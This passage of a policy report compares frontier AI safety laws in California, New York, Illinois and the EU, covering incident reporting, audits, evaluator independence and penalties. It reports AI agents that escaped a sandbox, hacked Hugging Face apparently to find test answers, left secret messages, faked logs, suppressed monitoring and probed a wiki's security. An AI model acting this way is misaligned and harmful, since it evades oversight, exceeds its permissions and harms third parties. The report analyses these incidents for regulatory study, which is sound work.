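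Under New York's RAISE Act, large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027 through a dedicated state portal. They will report to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), the part of the Department of Financial Services that implements the act. According to the National Law Review, they must renew their disclosure statements every two years, or earlier if a model changes owner or the reported facts change materially.

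Under the department's current guidance, summaries on internal use are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, so the summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April. A developer can follow a different schedule only if the office agrees in writing. The trade site The Paypers reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks.

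### Which incidents count, and how fast developers must report them

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

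New York and Illinois use an identical definition, according to Arnold and Llerena. Illinois will require reports of these incidents once SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Code instead sets its deadlines by the type of harm.

| Rules | Incident | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
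| SB 53 | One that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | When the developer discovers that risk |
| RAISE Act | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | When the developer determines that it occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so |
| RAISE Act | One that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | When the developer discovers that risk |
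| The Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| The Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days | Same |
| The Code | A person's death | 10 days | Same |
| The Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |

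The Code gives developers less time to report a cyberattack than a death, presumably because an attack may still be spreading. Developers must also file a report when they only suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that their model caused the harm.

The contents of the reports differ even more than the deadlines. On California's form, the developer gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. A first report under the Code must also identify the victims, the chain of events, the model and the developer's response, as far as the developer knows them. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the developer sends a final report that analyzes the causes.

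A company publishes a system card when it releases a model and chooses which episodes to describe, so system cards are not a substitute for mandatory reporting. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment, though others may have had escapes they did not disclose.

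### The Hugging Face break-in under California law

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox. Without being told to, the agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to their test. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

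Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI announced its own models were responsible and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident", in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

No court has ruled on whether this was a critical safety incident, so the answer depends on how the statute is interpreted. Two of the four definitions require death or bodily injury, and neither was reported. OpenAI had plausibly lost control of its agents, but under SB 53 a loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition based on catastrophic risk most naturally covers harm on the scale that the law defines as catastrophic, and nothing suggests that access to five datasets caused harm near that scale.

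The remaining definition, deception by a model, is harder to rule out because each of its conditions is debatable. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it wasn't clear whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Faked logs are good evidence of deceptive techniques. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to calling the agents "rogue" because she attributes such behaviour to faulty reward functions on an assigned task. Even if she is right about the cause, the statute's definition depends on the techniques a model used, and a reward function can teach a model to falsify its logs.

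SB 53's exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking ability, so KQED reads the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena also think the exclusion arguably does not apply.

They consider the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. They argue that most improvements in a model's abilities raise its potential for harm, and that a break-in with limited losses is far less severe than mass casualties. However, SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe. The agents did both without instructions, which is some evidence that the risk was higher than OpenAI had assumed. A developer could therefore defend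 not reporting this incident, but a regulator could reasonably disagree.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. He said this before METR published its findings about the logs. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

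Neither Mission Local nor KQED reports that OpenAI filed anything under SB 53, though an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Outsiders can't check with a records request because incident reports are exempt from the public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised, aggregated summary each year of the reports it has reviewed.

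### The same break-in under European and New York rules

The wording of the Code, which OpenAI has signed, fits the case much better. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including cyberattacks, and does not require anyone to have been hurt. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the AI Act and notes that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three other organisations, had each briefed them before going public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express). The officials expected more information and had not yet decided whether to follow up formally.

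A company that has not signed the Code could argue more easily that it had no duty to report. The Act's own definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law, but does not mention cyberattacks. Meta, which has not signed the Code, disclosed a similar breakout days after OpenAI did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

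It is less clear whether developers must report incidents involving unreleased models, because the Act mainly concerns models on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Constantin (2026) also notes, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. OpenAI's case involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The duty to report would have been harder to establish if only unreleased models had been involved.

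OpenAI has not treated all its incidents the same way. From May to early July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as a message board. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, and some of the agents also tried to exploit security flaws on the site. The European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report but would not say when, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

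A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident that month, which involved the code repository RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

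New York's incident rules were not yet in force. They use the same definition as California's, so they would have led to the same dispute, and only the deadline would have differed. Counting from 21 July, the day OpenAI publicly disclosed the event, the first report of a reportable incident would have been due by 24 July in New York, 26 July under the Code and 5 August in California.

### Gaps in the triggers, and the risk of too many reports

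A shorter deadline in California, such as the proposed 48 hours, would not by itself have made the break-in reportable. Most of the state's definitions of a critical safety incident require harm that officials would already have heard about. If a foreign intelligence agency copied Cedar's model weights and hurt nobody, Cedar would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident under SB 53, but it would have to report it within five days under the Code.

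The deception test has a different flaw. Arnold and Llerena point out that establishing whether a model deceived its developer or became more dangerous often takes an investigation, which an incident report is supposed to prompt. In the Hugging Face case, some of the best evidence became public only after state officials had announced their conclusion.

Agents that companies use in their daily work may soon provide a clearer case. California notes in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the company reported in October that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If an agent did this deceptively during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply, and a dispute over reporting would mostly be about whether the incident demonstrated greater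 catastrophic risk.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law by having developers monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face break-in would fit that description. An escape that stayed inside OpenAI's own network would not, because it would involve no third party. Theft of the weights would not fit either. The proposal as quoted also concerns monitoring, so lawmakers would still have to add a duty to report what the monitoring finds.

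The usual objection to wider reporting triggers is that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle. If a law had required a report for every escape, Anthropic would have had to file about 700 for Claude Mythos 5 alone after its weakened-sandbox test. Engineers would also have to write reports while still trying to contain a real incident, and a small state office could miss the serious cases among the trivial ones.

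That is a good reason to exclude behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, but a weak one for waiting until someone is hurt. According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, and that it had publicly reported 27 of them. These figures are unproven, but even if five developers each had 80 such incidents a year, the state would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week. By comparison, NASA's confidential reporting system for American aviation receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, many about events in which nobody was hurt, though it has experienced analysts to read them.

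To reduce the work further, Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers could send a short notice at first and a full report once they have dealt with the incident. Developers could also combine less urgent events into periodic reports, anonymised where appropriate. Regulators could narrow the reporting triggers as they learned which reports were useful, if the legislature gave them the power. Arnold and Llerena argue that under the present voluntary arrangement, a company that discloses its failures attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet.

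## Checks by outside evaluators and auditors

Most of what developers publish or file under these laws is their own account of their work. Outside evaluators can check it by testing the model or its safeguards, and auditors can check whether the company has done what its framework and the law require. The EU's Code of Practice requires outside testing with two exceptions, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. California and New York require neither, although several leading American developers have voluntarily promised to allow outside checks.

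Suppose Cedar promises in its framework to test before each release whether the model can break into a water company's network, and to have its risk officer review the result. An evaluator would run such a test and report what the model managed to do. An auditor would check Cedar's records to see whether the company ran its test and the officer saw the result, both before the release. Cedar could pass the audit with a dangerous model if it kept all its promises but had promised too little, or fail with a harmless model because it skipped the test.

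### Outside testing under the Code and SB 53

Signatories of the Code must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, in the wording quoted by AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. These tests come on top of the company's own. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer can go without them in only two cases:

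- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process.
- The developer has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and has failed.

The first exception saves a company from paying for the same test twice, and it no longer applies once a new model is clearly more capable than the old one. The second depends on whether outside testers are available. If only a few organisations can test a model's ability to help with biological weapons, and all of them are busy, Cedar can release its model without an outside test of that risk. Cedar would still have to account for the missing evidence when judging whether the risk was acceptable.

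Evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. In return, the developer gives them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators with only the public version may get nothing but refusals and learn little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards.

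The Code does not require an outside auditor. The company's internal audit staff and the AI Office are responsible for checking compliance.

SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well its safeguards work. The developer's transparency report must then summarize how far outside evaluators were involved. Cedar could write that it consults evaluators when it sees a need, and later report that none took part. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of the bill's audit duty first among changes made "to address opposition concerns". At the time, two technology industry groups opposed the bill and three more wanted amendments.

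### Yearly audits in Illinois

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first counts as large, whichever is later. If Birch's revenue passes $500 million during 2028, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029 and its audit duty begins 90 days later, on 1 April.

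The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and show that it is competent, including that it has experience employing or contracting with people with expertise in frontier model safety. The audit provision does not create a licence or register for auditors, so at first the developer judges whether a firm meets these conditions.

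The auditor checks compliance with the whole of the section on frameworks. Besides asking whether the company follows its framework, it has to look at the yearly review, the transparency reports, the summaries on internal use, the redactions and the ban on misleading statements. Its report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and advice on how to improve;
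- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
- the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have.

No item on this list covers the quality of the framework itself. An auditor who thought Cedar's thresholds were far too high could criticise the controls around them but would still have to report that Cedar had complied.

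Auditors are entitled to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require them to read the material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. These limits protect secrets that foreign intelligence agencies would want, but they make it harder for an auditor to prove a finding that the developer disputes.

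Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still keep its permitted redactions under the statute. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who has seen the full evidence.

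In Illinois, the duty to have a framework and the audits both begin on 1 January 2028. An auditor hired that week would have almost no record of compliance to examine, so the first useful reports will probably come later in 2028 or in 2029.

### California's register and New York's centre

California has regulated AI auditors before requiring any developer to be audited. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which creates a voluntary tier above it for "independent verification organizations" that the state recognises as having expertise in AI risks.

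Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who wants to sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 must register first. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That would include a check on whether Cedar follows the framework it published under SB 53, but probably not a test of Cedar's model alone.

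The law sets out who is too close to a company to audit it. A registered auditor may not:

- take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence;
- evaluate work that it designed, built or operated for the company;
- assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

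Reasonable fees do not count as a conflict of interest. An individual auditor may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit, but may do so once it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months. Licensed accountants satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following the standards of their profession.

Under AB 1405, auditors must also describe what they could not assess and any material gaps in their access, which the Illinois law does not expressly require. But the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. If an auditor breaks the rules, the Government Operations Agency can remove it from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

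The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the same agency to set the criteria for the voluntary tier by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, its handling of conflicts of interest and its freedom from control by the companies it assesses. A recognised organisation may charge market rates but may not accept a fee that depends on its findings. Each year it reports to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on funding changes that bear on its independence.

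A company might volunteer for an audit because it could help the company defend itself in court. If someone sues a developer for harm caused by its model, an audit to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Earlier versions of the bill, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered much stronger protection. If a private body approved by the Attorney General had certified the model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise.

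If criminals used Cedar's model to shut down a city's water supply and the city sued, the earlier version of the law would have given Cedar an advantage for holding a certificate, before the city presented any evidence. Under the law as passed, Cedar can show the jury that it had an audit, and the city can reply that the audit was shallow. Companies therefore have less reason to pay for an audit, but also less reason to look for a lenient certifier.

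BSA, a software trade group, still called the scheme premature in August 2026, though it welcomed amendments made on 24 August. These removed a proposed state commission and instructions for the state to write minimum and advanced safety standards. California will therefore judge the auditors but has no safety standard of its own for them to apply to a frontier model.

Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom moved up some of the deadlines by executive order. The agency must now publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. A law-firm summary on Mondaq gives two different dates for the opening of the auditors' register, 1 May 2027 and 1 December 2027. Newsom also used the order to ask experts to consider placing verification organisations inside frontier companies and having them check frameworks and risk assessments. In November he released proposals that would go as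 far as licensing verifiers. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

New York is using public money and donations to fund AI testing. According to The Paypers, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, will evaluate the safety and security of advanced AI systems and help the state review frameworks. It has $55 million in donations and capital. Because the RAISE Act requires no audit, the centre will probably need companies' cooperation to examine a model before release.

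| Instrument | Outside tests of the model | Outside audit of the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Required, with two exceptions | Not required |
| California, SB 53 | Developer describes how it uses third parties | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Required yearly from 2028 |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Developer promises to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | The same promise |

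### What companies have agreed to voluntarily

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests frontier models by agreement with the developers. The American one, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Later that year it worked with Britain's institute to test new models from both companies before release. In 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent, and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

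An institute that receives a finished model shortly before launch can't see how the company trained it or used it in-house. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with employee-level access. It has an interest in that conclusion because it was preparing to offer the service itself. But the break-in does support its case, since it came partly from a model that OpenAI had not released.

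In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in this way, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

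OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement does not give them the employee-level access that Altman pledged. OpenAI described the arrangement as a first phase and presented it as meeting the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge.

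The Accord, which President Trump presented to technology executives on 29 September, is easier to satisfy. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* quotes it as encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could meet that wording by having an outsider test its models, without ever letting one check whether it follows its framework. On 3 December, the signatories made a more specific promise to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that missed the date would break no law.

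### Who chooses and pays

Under both the Illinois law and the voluntary arrangements, companies choose their own auditors and evaluators, and usually pay them. Even if an auditor's fee doesn't depend on its findings, it may want to please the company so that it is hired again. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment on pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Normally each factory hired and paid its own auditor, and the auditors regularly reported pollution just under the legal limit when the real level was higher. For half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

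The risk from an AI model is harder to measure than pollution, so an AI auditor's errors are harder to expose and the auditor's independence is probably more important. None of the state laws assigns auditors to companies or pays them from a common fund.

Other business between an evaluator and a developer raises a related problem. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, though the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's criteria are looser. They exclude evaluators that hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally, and Accenture, with annual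 revenue of tens of billions of dollars, hardly depends on Anthropic. But even when a firm could easily survive losing a client, the team that serves the client may badly want to keep it.

AB 1405 has the better test, which is whether a relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgement. The Illinois rule against a "financial interest in the other party" could cover a joint business group, but its wording suggests shareholdings first, and a court may have to decide. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. This would remove the conflict of interest created by fees, but the non-profits would need long-term funding, and it is unclear who would provide it.

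### Access and numbers

An evaluator with no legal right of access depends on the company's goodwill and on staff who feel free to talk. Even an auditor that receives every document it requests can miss a problem that an employee would have mentioned. CNBC reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and it disputed that it discourages contact with evaluators. Mikita Balesni, one of those two employees, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to engage with outsiders.

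Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that giving evaluators access is of little use if they have too few resources or if their findings don't affect the company's decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results.

METR's team at Anthropic had six people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. John Strand, another security specialist in the article, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

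Krell's objection is stronger against open-ended evaluation than against a compliance audit. Six people can't review everything a frontier company does, but they might well be able to check whether it kept forty written promises. Qualified auditors are still scarce, however. If ten companies count as large frontier developers in 2028, six auditors each would mean sixty people, all with rare skills that the same companies want to hire. At present the work falls on what CNBC calls a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, and METR and Apollo each appear on more than one list. Large accounting firms could add staff quickly but would have to learn the subject. California's rule against using a company's recent employees protects independence but excludes some of the people who know the company's systems best. The Carnegie study *Trust but Verify* also concludes that California needs to strengthen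 its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

### Auditing a vague promise

An auditor can only hold a company to what its framework says. Suppose Cedar's framework promises that its safeguards will deny help to at least 90% of simulated attackers before release, but in the final test before launch they deny help to only 86%. The auditor would have to report a deviation. If Cedar had promised only "appropriate" safeguards, the same result would pass, as long as someone at Cedar had considered it and called it appropriate. Yearly audits could therefore encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because auditors can more easily find breaches of precise promises.

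Defenders of audits can answer that most frameworks also contain procedural commitments, such as who reviews a result and when, which an auditor can check even if the company's standards are loosely worded. An honest auditor can also report that a commitment was too vague to test, and in Illinois the public would probably be able to read that finding. The state safety standards that California dropped from SB 813 would have let auditors measure a company against more than its own commitments.

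METR reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report and agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had crossed an early warning threshold. Because Anthropic's policy sets no fixed test, a compliance auditor would have checked whether the staff wrote their argument and the executives made their decision, and could have passed the company without forming any view on the threshold. METR assessed whether the conclusion was right, which it could do because Anthropic showed it evidence that the company then kept from the public. Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois audit would have required Anthropic to show METR that evidence for that purpose or to accept METR's findings.

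## What happens when a company breaks or rewrites its framework

A company has no legal duty to follow a voluntary framework and can drop it whenever it likes. It may lose some trust, and regulators can use general consumer protection law against it if it misleads the public. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer that departs from its published framework breaks the law and can owe up to $1 million per violation, but it is still allowed to rewrite the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to satisfy the law and kept their older policies as voluntary ones.

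### Fines

According to the statute's text in AGORA, a large frontier developer can owe SB 53's penalty for any of four failures:

- not publishing or filing a required document;
- making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance;
- not reporting a critical safety incident;
- not following its own framework.

The size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, so someone who learns that a company skipped a promised test can complain to the state but can't sue the company under the Act. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that whistleblowers do have a right to sue. The penalty clause names only large developers, so Birch, the invented developer with $300 million in revenue, would not owe this penalty even if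 it hid an incident.

New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 set both limits ten times higher. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

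The table applies one maximum fine under each law to Cedar, which has $2 billion in revenue, and to a developer with $20 billion.

| Law | Cedar ($2 billion) | Developer with $20 billion | Time the larger developer needs to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million (0.05% of revenue) | $1 million (0.005%) | 26 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million (0.05%) | $1 million (0.005%) | 26 minutes |
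| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million (0.15%) | $3 million (0.015%) | 79 minutes |
| EU AI Act | $60 million (3%) | $600 million (3%) | 11 days |

If each month of delay costs Cedar $20 million in profit, California's maximum fine equals about a day and a half of delay and the European maximum equals three months. A company that cared only about money would therefore pay the Californian fine rather than hold a model back for a week to fix a safeguard, but the European fine would give it a much stronger reason to wait.

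The American totals could be higher than the table suggests, because the fines apply per violation and SB 53 does not define what counts as one. If Cedar promised to test a safeguard before every release and skipped the test for five models, a court could reasonably count five violations. It is less clear whether a single release without the test would count as one violation or as one for each day the model stayed on sale. Even so, for the larger developer, it would take 600 maximum fines in California to equal one maximum fine in Europe.

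Besides being fined, a company that breaches its framework may lose customers, and people harmed by its model may use the breach as evidence in their own lawsuits. SB 53 expressly leaves other legal duties and remedies in place. But somebody has to discover the breach first, and California has no routine check for breaches. Illinois will require yearly audit reports to list material deviations from a company's framework.

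### Orders and demands for information

SB 53 gives the Attorney General no power to order a model off the market, and the fine is its only remedy when a company breaks its framework. The European Commission has had much wider powers since August 2026. Suppose that it suspects Cedar's safeguards are too weak:

1. The Commission asks Cedar for documents. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and Cedar can be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer as well as for breaking the Act's main duties.
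2. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require Cedar to reduce the risk. It can also require Cedar to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company before requiring such measures. If Cedar offers to improve its safeguards, the Commission can issue a decision that makes this voluntary commitment legally binding and closes the matter.

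The AI Office's requests of 29 August and its later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents belong to the first of these steps and are not findings that anyone broke the Act.

California penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, while Europe fines it for breaking the Act. Suppose Cedar promised safeguards that deny help to 90% of simulated attackers, then released its model when they denied help to only 86%. In California, Cedar has broken its framework, whether or not 86% was safe enough. In Europe, the Commission would have to show that Cedar failed to assess or mitigate the risk adequately. The missed target would be good evidence of that, but not proof. A company that followed a very lax framework to the letter would avoid a penalty in California but could still be fined in Europe.

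### Changing the text

Cedar can legally avoid the Californian fine by changing its promise before it releases the model. SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification doesn't have to meet any standard, and no official has to approve it. Cedar could lower its target from 90% to 85%, explain that the tests had proved stricter than real attacks, and release the model.

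The 30 days leave a gap between adopting a change and having to publish it. If Cedar adopts the lower target on 1 March and releases the model on 2 March, it has until 31 March to publish the change, and until it does, the public can read only the old target. Cedar could argue that its framework is whatever it most recently adopted. The Attorney General could answer that the Act requires the company to publish the framework it complies with, and that leaving the old target on the website is a misleading statement about how Cedar manages its risks. The Attorney General's argument looks stronger, but no court has considered either. A change can't excuse a breach that happened before it.

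The EU Code has a tighter procedure for changing a framework. A signatory must record how and why it made the change and give the AI Office the unredacted update within five business days after the update is confirmed. More importantly, the company must still be able to justify the risk as acceptable under the revised framework.

The case for allowing amendments is that a test in a framework may become useless within months. If changing the framework were hard, companies would either keep running bad tests or promise very little at the start. Publishing the changes also has some value, because journalists and rival companies can compare the two versions and ask why a company lowered a target just before a launch. Companies faced the same public pressure when their frameworks were voluntary, but under SB 53 they can't loosen a framework and keep the change secret for long.

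### Which document binds Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), published thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, introduced the Frontier Compliance Framework. The framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote that it would serve as the company's framework under SB 53, and that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its "voluntary safety policy".

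Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Because the pledge was in the voluntary document, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify the change, although Anthropic published the new version. If the pledge had been in the compliance document, Anthropic could still have removed it but would have had to publish its reasons.

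In the December announcement, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". It was referring to transparency practices such as publishing a framework and system cards, which the law does secure. The pause pledge was a promise about conduct, and the law protects such promises only if the company puts them in the binding text.

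A binding framework can be broader than a voluntary one. Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, while its binding compliance framework includes them among the risks the company assesses and mitigates. Anthropic's obligations for a model that hacks well are therefore in the compliance framework.

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish "a" framework covering ten subjects, which suggests one document that the developer designates. This is the more natural reading of the Act, and under it Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy matters in California mainly through the ban on misleading statements, which would bar Anthropic from claiming to follow the policy while ignoring it. A regulator might still argue that the policy binds Anthropic too, because the Act defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as "documented technical and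 organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the policy fits that description fairly well.

OpenAI has had a similar arrangement since May 2026. Its Frontier Governance Framework is the document for SB 53 and the Code, while its promise to halt development at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework.

That promise came under scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in in July. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the model involved looked "awfully like" it met the Critical criteria for cybersecurity, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed that the model reached that level on a plain reading of the framework. In August, OpenAI announced it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

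Under SB 53's 30-day rule, OpenAI owes California a justification for that revision if it materially changes the Frontier Governance Framework, but may owe none if it changes only the Preparedness Framework. Either way, the new wording would not settle whether OpenAI followed the old wording in July.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

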